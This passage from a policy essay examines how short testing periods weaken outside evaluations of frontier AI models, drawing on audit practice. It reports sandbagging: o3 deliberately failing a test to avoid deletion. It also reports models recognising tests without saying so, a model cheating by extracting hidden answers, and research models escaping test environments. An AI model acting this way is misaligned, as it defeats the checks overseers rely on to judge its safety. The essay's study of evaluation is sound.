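Assessors can also overestimate a model's abilities when they score cheating or a memorised answer as a success. Charnock and colleagues note that more time can reduce these overestimates as well. In the assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, undetected cheating would have raised the time horizon by about an hour, while the faulty tasks lowered it by about three quarters of an hour.

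False alarms are more likely to be corrected, though, because a developer about to release a model has much more reason to look for mistakes in an alarming result than in a reassuring one.

### The odds of missing a rare behaviour

Time matters in a simpler way when an assessor is looking for something a model does only occasionally, such as the falsified data labels that Apollo found with GPT-6 Astra. The same calculation applies to any behaviour that appears in a fraction p of runs:

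chance of missing it in n runs = (1 − p)^n

Suppose a behaviour appears in 1 run in 200, and the assessor can complete and check 20 runs a day. In five days the assessor does 100 runs and has a 61 percent chance of missing the behaviour, since 0.995^100 ≈ 0.61. In thirty days the assessor does 600 runs, and the chance falls to 5 percent. The table also gives the chances for a more common behaviour and a rarer one.

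| Testing time | Runs | Chance of missing 1 in 50 | Chance of missing 1 in 200 | Chance of missing 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 100 | 13% | 61% | 90% |
| 10 days | 200 | 2% | 37% | 82% |
| 20 days | 400 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 67% |
| 30 days | 600 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

An assessor who never sees a behaviour in n test runs can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the behaviour could still occur in about 3 percent of runs, which would be very common for a model that millions of people use every day.

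The calculation assumes that someone notices the behaviour whenever it occurs. METR had found that its automated monitor caught 79 percent of artificial examples of a model reasoning about deliberate underperformance. If an assessor relied on a monitor that missed a fifth of cases, the chance of missing the 1-in-200 behaviour after thirty days would rise from 5 to 9 percent.

This calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the rate stays constant. The rate may change if the developer sends a new checkpoint halfway through, and the runs aren't independent if the behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose there are twenty kinds of situation, and the model misbehaves in a tenth of runs in one of them and never in the others, so the average is still 1 in 200. An assessor who picks five of the twenty at random and does twenty runs in each will miss the behaviour 78 percent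 of the time. With thirty days and 600 runs in the same five situations, the assessor will still miss it 75 percent of the time, because that is the chance that the five don't include the situation where the model misbehaves. Spreading the 600 runs over all twenty situations lowers the chance of missing it to 4 percent. The extra days therefore help much more if the assessor uses them to write new scenarios.

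### How much scores rise with effort

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far scores depend on the number of tokens a model may use. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual on five public tests. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit more than one answer. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right.

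| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
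| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software tests gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on those tests rose by about 25 percent between budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual small budget.

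The gains on the first two tests are less certain than they look. The researchers used only twelve FrontierMath problems, and the gain varied widely between models. They also counted an attempt as a success if any of up to 999 submitted answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but less so when someone asks a model a question they cannot answer themselves.

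The effect is larger in hacking tests. AISI estimated that the most capable models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so an assessor who keeps last year's budget may underestimate this year's models more than last year's.

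AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier study with the assessor Irregular. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase could move a model from one risk category to another.

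Larger token budgets are not prohibitively expensive. The average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost about $3,550.

Long attempts can use up much of a short testing period. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that a model can use up to about 7.3 million tokens in the 3.3 hours that TerminalBench usually allows. At that pace, an attempt with 50 million tokens would take about 23 hours. An assessor can run many attempts in parallel if the developer permits it, but cannot speed up a single one. If it finds a fault in the scaffold and has to start again, the new attempt takes about another day. Five days allow about five consecutive rounds, and fewer if the assessor stops to read the results between them.

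METR's results are a reason not to expect such gains everywhere. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved only modestly after its first 5 million tokens. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found no gain from replacing METR's standard scaffolds with the developers' own coding tools, Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5.

Elicitation is still worthwhile, because METR had already put work into its standard scaffold. In a rough comparison, METR measured a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of less than an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold. An assessor who had time to set up only Codex might have reported less than half the time horizon that METR found. A team that has worked on its scaffold before the testing period loses less when the period is short.

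### Trading time for access and information

A developer that cannot offer an assessor more days could offer more access to the model or more information about it. Charnock and colleagues treat access, information, and time as three separate things an assessor needs, and ask how far one can make up for another.

Deeper access can reduce the number of runs an assessor needs. With ordinary access, an assessor has to sample a model's answers hundreds of times to find one that appears in 1 run in 200. If the developer also reveals the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, the assessor may be able to read that 0.5 percent probability directly. This works best for short answers, because a hacking task with thousands of steps has no single probability to look up.

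Better information can also save time, because an assessor who knows what the developer's own tests found can interpret its own results faster and skip some dead ends. But reading takes time too. If a developer hands over several hundred pages on Monday and wants findings on Friday, the assessor will get little use out of them. Charnock and colleagues conclude that short testing periods reduce the value of extra information, and that assessors typically need more time to use additional kinds of access.

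Finding some problems also requires a particular kind of access. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, may be very hard to find by sending inputs to the model, however many days the assessor has. It is easier to find with access to the model's internal workings.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
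|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Some internal data, and further training of the model | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Full internal access | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

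The levels distinguish kinds of access better than amounts of time. Charnock and colleagues write that level 1 leaves assessors too little time to repeat tests or design their own, while level 2 allows both, yet the two levels have the same minimum period. Assessors have more to do each day at level 2, so a developer that moved up from level 1 without adding days could leave them more rushed.

They also assume that staffing stays the same, so each extra day adds expert hours. They acknowledge that the model may change too much in 20 business days for the results to apply to the released version.

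### When more days would not help

Some tests are too easy to show the limits of what models can do. AISI reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow hacking tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. Another month of the same tasks would not reveal the models' limits, and harder tasks take far longer to build than any testing period allows. A reply in the forum thread *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that new tasks are especially hard to produce when people must first complete them to establish how long they take. That work had already taken several researcher-years.

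Cheating can also make a result unusable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
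|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. More runs would have narrowed the intervals, but they would also have included more cheating, and METR would still have had to decide how to count it. Extra days might have helped if METR had spent them rewriting the tasks, since it believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. METR still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks.

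More time also does little to help assessors when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. According to O'Brien, OpenAI and Apollo gave o3 a chemistry test in 2025 with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. An assessor who couldn't see its written reasoning could easily have mistaken this for ignorance.

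The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that models often recognise when they are being tested and that this is hard to detect. O'Brien reports that the model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, so we cannot tell from these figures how many results were misleading.

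Suppose, though, that a model misbehaves in 1 run in 200 in ordinary use, but recognises four tests out of five and never misbehaves in those. An assessor would then see the misbehaviour in 1 test run in 1,000. After thirty days at twenty runs a day, the assessor would have a 55 percent chance of missing it, compared with 5 percent if the model recognised no tests. If the model recognised every test, the assessor would never see the misbehaviour.

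An assessor could use extra time to build more realistic tests, but it may also need a different kind of access. O'Brien argues that access to a model's internal workings would let assessors use techniques that neutralise the model's awareness of being tested. METR worried that future models might appear better behaved because they had learned to evade monitoring. It wrote that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which assessors do not get in traditional pre-release tests.

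## Whether findings about auditors apply to AI assessors

The case for applying the research on auditors to AI assessors is an argument by analogy:

1. Time pressure leads auditors to cut steps.
2. AI assessors work under comparable pressure.
3. They have similar reasons and opportunities to cut steps.
4. Readers cannot see the cuts.
5. Therefore AI assessments are at risk of the same erosion, in which reports still look complete but rest on less evidence.

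General searches turned up no study of how AI assessors behave when they run short of time. The argument from auditors can therefore establish a risk, but not that AI assessors skip steps and hide it. Researchers could get direct evidence by surveying assessors anonymously, as Rhode did with auditors, or by giving them a fictional assessment with a loose or a tight deadline.

### What carries over from auditing

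Auditors admit to cutting steps, and studies of audits, patents and drug approvals mostly suggest that hurried reviews are worse. But auditors blame budgets more than deadlines, while AI assessors mostly complain about deadlines.

In one respect this makes the assessors' position worse. Auditors who run out of budget often work unpaid before they skip anything, but a short testing period leaves assessors little time to do the same. The earlier team of four had 400 hours of work and one week to do it. Even if each of them worked 70 hours instead of 40, they would finish only 280 hours of work and have to cut the other 120.

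AI assessors can cut work openly, and one of auditors' main reasons for hiding cuts applies less to them. Many auditors signed off steps they had skipped because they thought the steps were pointless but the audit programme still required them. An AI assessor who thinks a test is pointless can usually remove it from the plan.

### Whether the pressure is comparable

Deadline pressure depends on how much work has to be done in the time available. A week may be enough to repeat last month's tests on a minor update but far too short to build a new test. A researcher can compare an audit's workload with the time available by using the hours in the audit programme, but the published figures for AI assessments omit the hours that the planned work needed.

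The best evidence that assessors are short of time is what they have said and done about it. METR called its time with o3 relatively short, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's refusal is stronger evidence than a complaint, because an assessor that withholds its conclusion gives up some of its influence. Both cases concern deadlines, and there is much less evidence that assessors run out of paid hours.

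### Fees, missions and future access

Audit firms depend on fees from the companies they audit, and many auditors believe they must meet budgets to be promoted. Some AI assessors have different incentives. METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no money from frontier developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded assessors to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

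Assessors may also be more eager than auditors to find problems. Many chose the work because they worry about AI, and a striking discovery brings them attention. An assessor in a hurry might therefore be more tempted to skip a check that could overturn an alarming result than a test that could reveal a danger.

The data scientist Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that assessors are so independent.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding and staff of the Forum's twelve member organisations and finds close ties to the AI industry and to effective altruist charities. A donor who worries about AI has no obvious reason to want a danger missed, so charitable money does not create the same motive as an audit fee. But some donors may also own shares in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the Forum's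 independence rules, AEF-1, let donors keep such stakes undisclosed.

He also criticises AEF-1's checklist for asking only whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer at the time. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, and the checklist answer was still "No". The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replies that expertise is rare, so people will move between developers and assessors, and that critics should point to specific bad decisions. Ties like these give people a motive to skip tests but are not evidence that anyone has done so.

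The same commenter gives more weight to the concern that assessors who speak out will lose access to models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators say they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and she did not name the evaluators. Still, assessors could come to depend on future access instead of fees, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent this.

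A low audit fee helps create the shortage of time, whereas an AI assessor's need for future access discourages it from disclosing the shortage in published work. The need for access therefore affects whether outsiders learn that an assessor skipped a step more than it affects whether the assessor skips one.

Some assessors have complained without losing access. After METR complained about o3, OpenAI still gave it three weeks with GPT-5. In November 2026, OpenAI signed up four embedded assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing it to. But these are two of the best-known assessors, and dropping either would attract attention. A small organisation has less protection, and a non-disclosure agreement might stop it from explaining why its access ended.

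Assessors also have fewer opportunities to fake some kinds of work. An automated test normally leaves logs on the assessor's computers and a record of requests on the developer's. Reading transcripts leaves less of a trace, as do audit steps that produce little paperwork, so "We reviewed the transcripts" could mean that someone read 400 attempts closely or skimmed 40.

### What readers can see

Outsiders usually see little of an assessment. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* gives the example of research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed this, but outsiders had no way to discover or verify it themselves. *Audit Cards*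 (2025) adds that current AI rules often give little guidance on how to report an audit.

Some assessors publish a lot about their limits. METR (2026) explained that its choice of tasks might favour or disadvantage AI models compared with people, and that developers can train models on any task that software can grade. Its report on the Hugging Face incident had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code, as Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report, acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that publishing the evidence makes it easier to tell which assessors are competent and harder for developers to get away with hiring friendly ones.

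However, readers can't tell from a general warning whether an assessor skipped a step. A warning that test tasks differ from real work applies to almost every result an assessor publishes, whether the team ran all twelve of its planned tests or only seven. METR sometimes gives more useful detail, as when it reported how little of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning it had examined. But without the original plan, readers can see only the omissions that the assessor chooses to mention.

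Investors cannot read an auditor's working papers, and readers of an AI risk assessment cannot read the assessor's. PCAOB inspectors can read the auditor's, but AI assessors have no comparable inspector. If an AI assessor skips work to meet a deadline and readers don't notice, the omission is therefore less likely to be discovered later.

### Work without a fixed programme or an opinion

An auditor can sign off prematurely only on a required step. AI assessors often have no fixed programme of steps and usually give no formal opinion, so one could object that the concept of premature sign-off doesn't apply to them.

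METR's account of its own role supports this objection. It has said that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and was not formally expected to inform the release with its findings. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its priority was to develop methods that governments, developers or other assessors could use.

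This is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, because a research group that studies what it can in a week and reports the results accurately has not broken a promise to do more.

Without a set programme of tests, an AI assessor has no checklist to sign off falsely, but skipped tests are harder to detect, so the evidence is less well protected. Suppose a team discusses eight possible tests, has time for five and publishes those five. Every sentence in its report may be true, and a reviewer would find no blank line or false initial to show that three tests were left out. An audit programme would have listed all eight.

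Readers may also treat the work as an audit whatever the assessor calls it. METR issued its statement because people were confused about whether it was an auditor. A developer can truthfully write in a system card that a respected organisation tested the model, and many readers will be reassured without checking how extensive the testing was.

### Automated tests

Another objection is that software does not get tired or anxious about a deadline. If it runs the same 200 attempts in a rushed week as in a quiet month, time pressure can affect less of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can reproduce them.

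Automation protects test runs from deadline pressure better than it protects the checking of results. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 200 attempts, and the software records a 15 percent success rate. In 80 of the failures, the connection dropped before the model finished. Without those attempts, the rate is 30 out of 120, or 25 percent. The software would keep reporting 15 percent until someone examined the failed attempts, which a team in a hurry might not do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that the systems used to run evaluations can introduce failures that nobody notices, and that high scores often mislead the teams that rely on them.

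Automated tests are also unsuited to some of what assessors want to know. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing practices are a poor fit for systems that act on their own over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. People still have to design the situations in which such a system might misbehave and interpret what it does there.

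### Three hypothetical assessments

Suppose an assessor has five days to test whether a model can hack. The assessor plans to run 60 tasks, read the failed attempts, fix any faults in the test software and rerun the affected attempts. By Thursday night, the model has solved 15 tasks. Of the 45 failures, 20 appear to have been caused by software faults, and there is no time to rerun them.

One assessor reports a score of 25 percent and adds that it had planned to repeat 20 suspect attempts but ran out of time. The evidence is weaker than planned, but a reader can work out how much weaker, because the score would have been 35 out of 60, or 58 percent, if the model had solved all 20. This assessor is like the junior auditor who notes in the working papers that she didn't send the letters.

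A less open assessor reports 25 percent and does not mention the missing re-runs. This corresponds to premature sign-off, because the team skipped a planned step without replacing it and presented the test as finished. The match is exact if the team marked the re-runs as complete in its tracking sheet, or claimed in the methods section, perhaps copied from an earlier report, that it repeated faulty attempts. If the team never planned any re-runs, it has made no false record, but the reader is no better off, since the true score could still be anywhere from 25 to 58 percent.

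Now suppose the assessor planned a different test, of whether the model can break into a realistic copy of a company's network. The assessor has no time to build the network, so it runs a public benchmark of short hacking exercises instead. The model scores 40 percent, and the assessor concludes that the model probably could not break into a company's network.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers three questions for a case like this: what is being claimed, what was tested, and what evidence connects the two. Here the claim is about a long attack on a network, but the test consisted of short exercises, and the assessor has given no reason to think that a model that fails many of the exercises would also fail at the attack. The score may also be too high if the model saw the public exercises in training.

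The swap is a reduced-quality act, much like an auditor replacing hard-to-trace customers with easy ones. It is not strictly premature sign-off, because the assessor did replace the missing step. The assessor could avoid the problem by reporting the score as a result on short exercises and drawing no conclusion about networks. Publishing the score under the name of the planned test would also create a false record.

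Of these cases, the silent omission and the overstated benchmark seem more likely to spread than outright false statements, because an assessor can commit either without faking a log, writing a false sentence, or intending to mislead. The comparison with auditors therefore gives more reason to worry about thin evidence than about lying.

### Whether time is the main constraint

All of this assumes that more time would substantially improve AI assessments. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines a different problem, which is how to ensure that the results are useful now that leading developers have promised to let outsiders into their operations. An assessor could spend months inside a developer and still produce little evidence if it couldn't run its own experiments or publish what it learned.

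According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Apollo Research (2026) also called for deeper access to help with models that recognise tests. More time would solve only some of these problems. If a developer has already decided to release a model whatever the assessor finds, a more thorough test will not change the decision.

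Cotra, writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, thinks the science itself is too immature for much of the work people now want from assessors. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. Developers' claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and no developer makes public claims that cover all the important questions. She thinks assessors should produce much more evidence by forming hypotheses about the risks and finding creative ways to test them.

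If Cotra is right, two more weeks of today's tests might add little. Assessors also have less to skip, because nobody knows which steps a proper assessment should include. But the research she wants also takes time. A team that has to invent a method needs longer than one with a checklist, and it cannot easily predict when it will finish. Her argument therefore counts more against adding a few days before each release than against giving assessors more time overall.

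Apollo is more optimistic about verification. In its design for embedded assessments, assessors confirm or refute developers' claims that their models are safe from scheming. This could answer part of Cotra's objection if developers made their claims precise enough to test, but someone would still have to invent good tests.

The value of extra time probably depends on the risk being assessed. Assessors already have tests for hacking ability, and larger token budgets and repaired software can change the results substantially, so another week could change their conclusions. To assess whether a model would resist human control, they may need better methods and deeper access before another week makes much difference.

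## Limited conclusions and refusals to conclude

An assessor that runs out of time can publish a conclusion and explain how the missing work weakens it, or it can decline to conclude. Auditors have detailed rules for choosing between the two, while AI assessors have mostly decided case by case.

### How auditors report missing evidence

A scope limitation is anything that stops an auditor from gathering enough evidence for a clean opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* lists the timing of the auditor's work as a possible cause, along with restrictions imposed by the client and inadequate records. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* gives the example of an auditor appointed too late to watch the company count its stock.

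A missed procedure need not limit the conclusion if another procedure supplies the evidence. Under the PCAOB's *AI 23* (here "AI" stands for "auditing interpretation"), an auditor who missed the stock count because of timing but satisfies herself about the stock in another way need not mention the omission.

If no substitute works, she has to judge how much an undetected error could matter. Under the international standard, this depends on whether the possible error is material, meaning large enough to matter to people who use the accounts, and whether it is pervasive. An error is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, if it could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps this definition.

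Suppose a company has assets of $50 million, and its auditor cannot check a $3 million stake in a foreign business. She would probably give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the stake. If she could not check stock and property worth $35 million, she would have to issue a disclaimer of opinion, which formally states that she expresses no opinion and gives the reasons.

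The international standard has a stricter procedure for limitations that the client's management imposes. The auditor first asks management to remove the limitation. If management refuses, she tells the people who oversee it, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If she can't find one and the possible errors are material and pervasive, she withdraws from the audit where that is practicable and legal. If she can't withdraw, she disclaims an opinion. Before withdrawing, she tells the board about any misstatements she has found.

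A developer's release date resembles a limitation that management imposes on an audit, because the developer can move it. An AI assessor could follow the same steps as an auditor: ask for more time, then take the problem to the developer's board, and only then publish a limited conclusion or withdraw.

The PCAOB's rules on wording would also be useful to AI assessors. A qualification has to describe the limitation's possible effects on the accounts. An auditor may not write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception then concerns the missing work rather than what might be wrong with the accounts. She also has to explain the limitation in her own report rather than leave it to a note written by the client.

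An auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the procedures she performed, since the list might overshadow the disclaimer. She should still disclose any reservations she has about the accounts. Her report therefore includes evidence against the accounts but omits partial evidence in their favor. This approach suits tests of what an AI model can do, because a model's success at a task proves more than its failure.

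### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research came close to a disclaimer in early 2026. Its second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 arrived on Monday 26 January, two days after the first, and Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo had at most eight weekdays to test that checkpoint before the release.

According to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence. Apollo judged that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported the decision in the model's system card and warned that Apollo's testing was not evidence for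 or against the model's alignment.

The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* attributes the failure to the model's awareness of being tested, and complains that the system card buried it as a "procedural footnote". The schedule also contributed, because the model's awareness made new experiments necessary and there was no time to develop them. It is hard to know how much longer Apollo would have needed, or whether the experiments would have worked, so the case is better evidence that the period was too short than that a few more weeks would have been enough.

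An auditor would object that the passage combines a refusal to conclude with good news, the absence of egregious misalignment, because a reader in a hurry may remember only the good news. Readers would have lost little if the good news had been left out. If assessors always report serious problems, even when they decline to conclude, readers can infer from their silence that the preliminary tests found none.

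### METR's caveats and best guesses

METR took the other course with o3 and o4-mini in 2025, publishing its results with a warning that more elicitation would probably raise the scores. This is better than a general warning about the limits of testing because readers learn which way the error is likely to run, though not how large it might be. The size matters because a release decision may not change if the reported time horizon is 10 percent too low, but might if it is half the true figure.

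METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is harder to classify. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" and said it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the changes, points out that Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

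METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

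An auditor who thought the evidence was inadequate and the possible errors were pervasive would have to disclaim an opinion, and could not add that the accounts were probably fine. The rule makes sense for accounts because investors want assurance and might mistake an auditor's guess for it. The case for allowing a best guess is stronger in AI, because somebody has to decide whether to use or release the model even when nobody can offer assurance. A guess from people who have read the non-public report is better than nothing, if readers can also see how weak the evidence is.

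METR has previously judged the truth of a claim separately from the strength of the developer's argument for it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR had much more non-public data on this topic when it reviewed the August report. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a simple verdict of "agree" or "disagree" would have hidden.

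### How much a conclusion can bear

Readers need a quick way to tell a lightweight review from a deep one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the assessor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the developer | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
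| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the developer's word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Risks across the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, and that the developer has not deceived the assessor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

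A label like this is harder to misread than a paragraph of caveats. If a developer cites an AAL-1 assessment as proof that the whole company is safe, anyone who knows the scale can see that the assessment cannot support the claim.

Levels such as AAL-2 mostly describe what the assessor had to take on trust. A team could have access to training records and staff interviews, as AAL-2 might require, but only three days to use them. If the report stated only the level of access, that team's conclusion would look stronger than one from a team with less access and a month to test. Assessors should therefore report, alongside the level, whether they had time to finish the work it implies.

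Brundage and colleagues also want findings to include the assumptions they depend on, and to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. METR's October conclusion, for example, depended mainly on the limited abilities of Anthropic's models as of July 2026, so it would give little reassurance about a much more capable model released three months later, even if Anthropic's safeguards had not changed.

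### What to disclose about time

The standard report that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover an audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Information about time could go under scope. In the earlier example of an assessor with five days to test a model's hacking ability, the disclosure might look like this:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates | Access to an early checkpoint on Monday 2 March; findings due on Friday 6 March; no access to the released version |
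| Hours | 200 planned, 160 worked |
| Planned steps | Run 60 tasks, read every failed attempt, fix faults in the test software, rerun the affected attempts |
| Steps dropped | 20 suspect attempts not rerun |
| Reason | The deadline; the remaining 40 hours had funding |
| Effect on the conclusion | The score was 25 percent but could have been as high as 58 percent |

The last row matters most. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent, the missing reruns could change the decision, so the assessor should not conclude that the model falls below the threshold. If the threshold were 70 percent, the same omission would hardly matter. Readers cannot tell which case applies if the report says only that time was limited.

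The stated reason also lets readers see that this team needed more days rather than more money.

METR already discloses some of the limits of its assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk from AI agents inside four developers, opens with the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March. For its later work on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A table of finished and unfinished steps would be no harder to produce. Such entries could be added to the existing checklist in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

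An assessor could avoid having to report dropped steps by planning very few. Writing the plan before testing begins and sharing it with someone outside the team would make this harder. The plan will still have to change as the assessor learns about the model, so the report should distinguish steps the team dropped because they turned out to be pointless from those it dropped for lack of time.

### Whether caveats change anything

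A developer's summary can omit a caveat that was in the assessor's report. Anthropic could truthfully write that METR agreed the risk was low and leave out the qualification. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, and few people will look for what was left out. Auditors have less of this problem because they write the opinion themselves. AI assessors could similarly ask to write a paragraph, stating their conclusion and its limits, that the developer must print whole or not at all.

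The developer may also control what the assessor can publish elsewhere. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that confidential information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold details of training methods, but withholding the number of days an assessor had or the tests it didn't finish would be hard to justify on those grounds. Apollo has a right to explain the limits of its embedded work at OpenAI.

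A more serious objection is that an AI assessor's refusal to conclude binds nobody. The SEC generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor disclaims an opinion on them, so an auditor's refusal creates an immediate problem for the company. Apollo's refusal created no such problem for Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. More candid reports would not remove Anthropic's power to do so.

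Disclosure could also become so routine that readers skip it, for example if every assessment carries the same sentence about limited time. Assessors could also falsify a required list of dropped steps. An assessor that writes "none" after dropping three steps has made the kind of false record that auditors admit to making. But a false entry is riskier than not mentioning the steps at all, because a colleague or later reviewer can check it against the plan and the logs.

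Even a disclosure that changes no release decision is useful to outsiders. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. If twenty reports listed their dropped steps and fifteen had dropped the same test, developers and governments would know that the test doesn't fit into the usual testing period. The forum complaint about Claude Opus 4.6 was possible only because Apollo had declined to draw a conclusion and Anthropic had published that fact. If Apollo had instead published a reassuring result from its preliminary tests without mentioning the experiments it had no time to develop, critics would have had no evidence to cite.

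## Minimum testing periods

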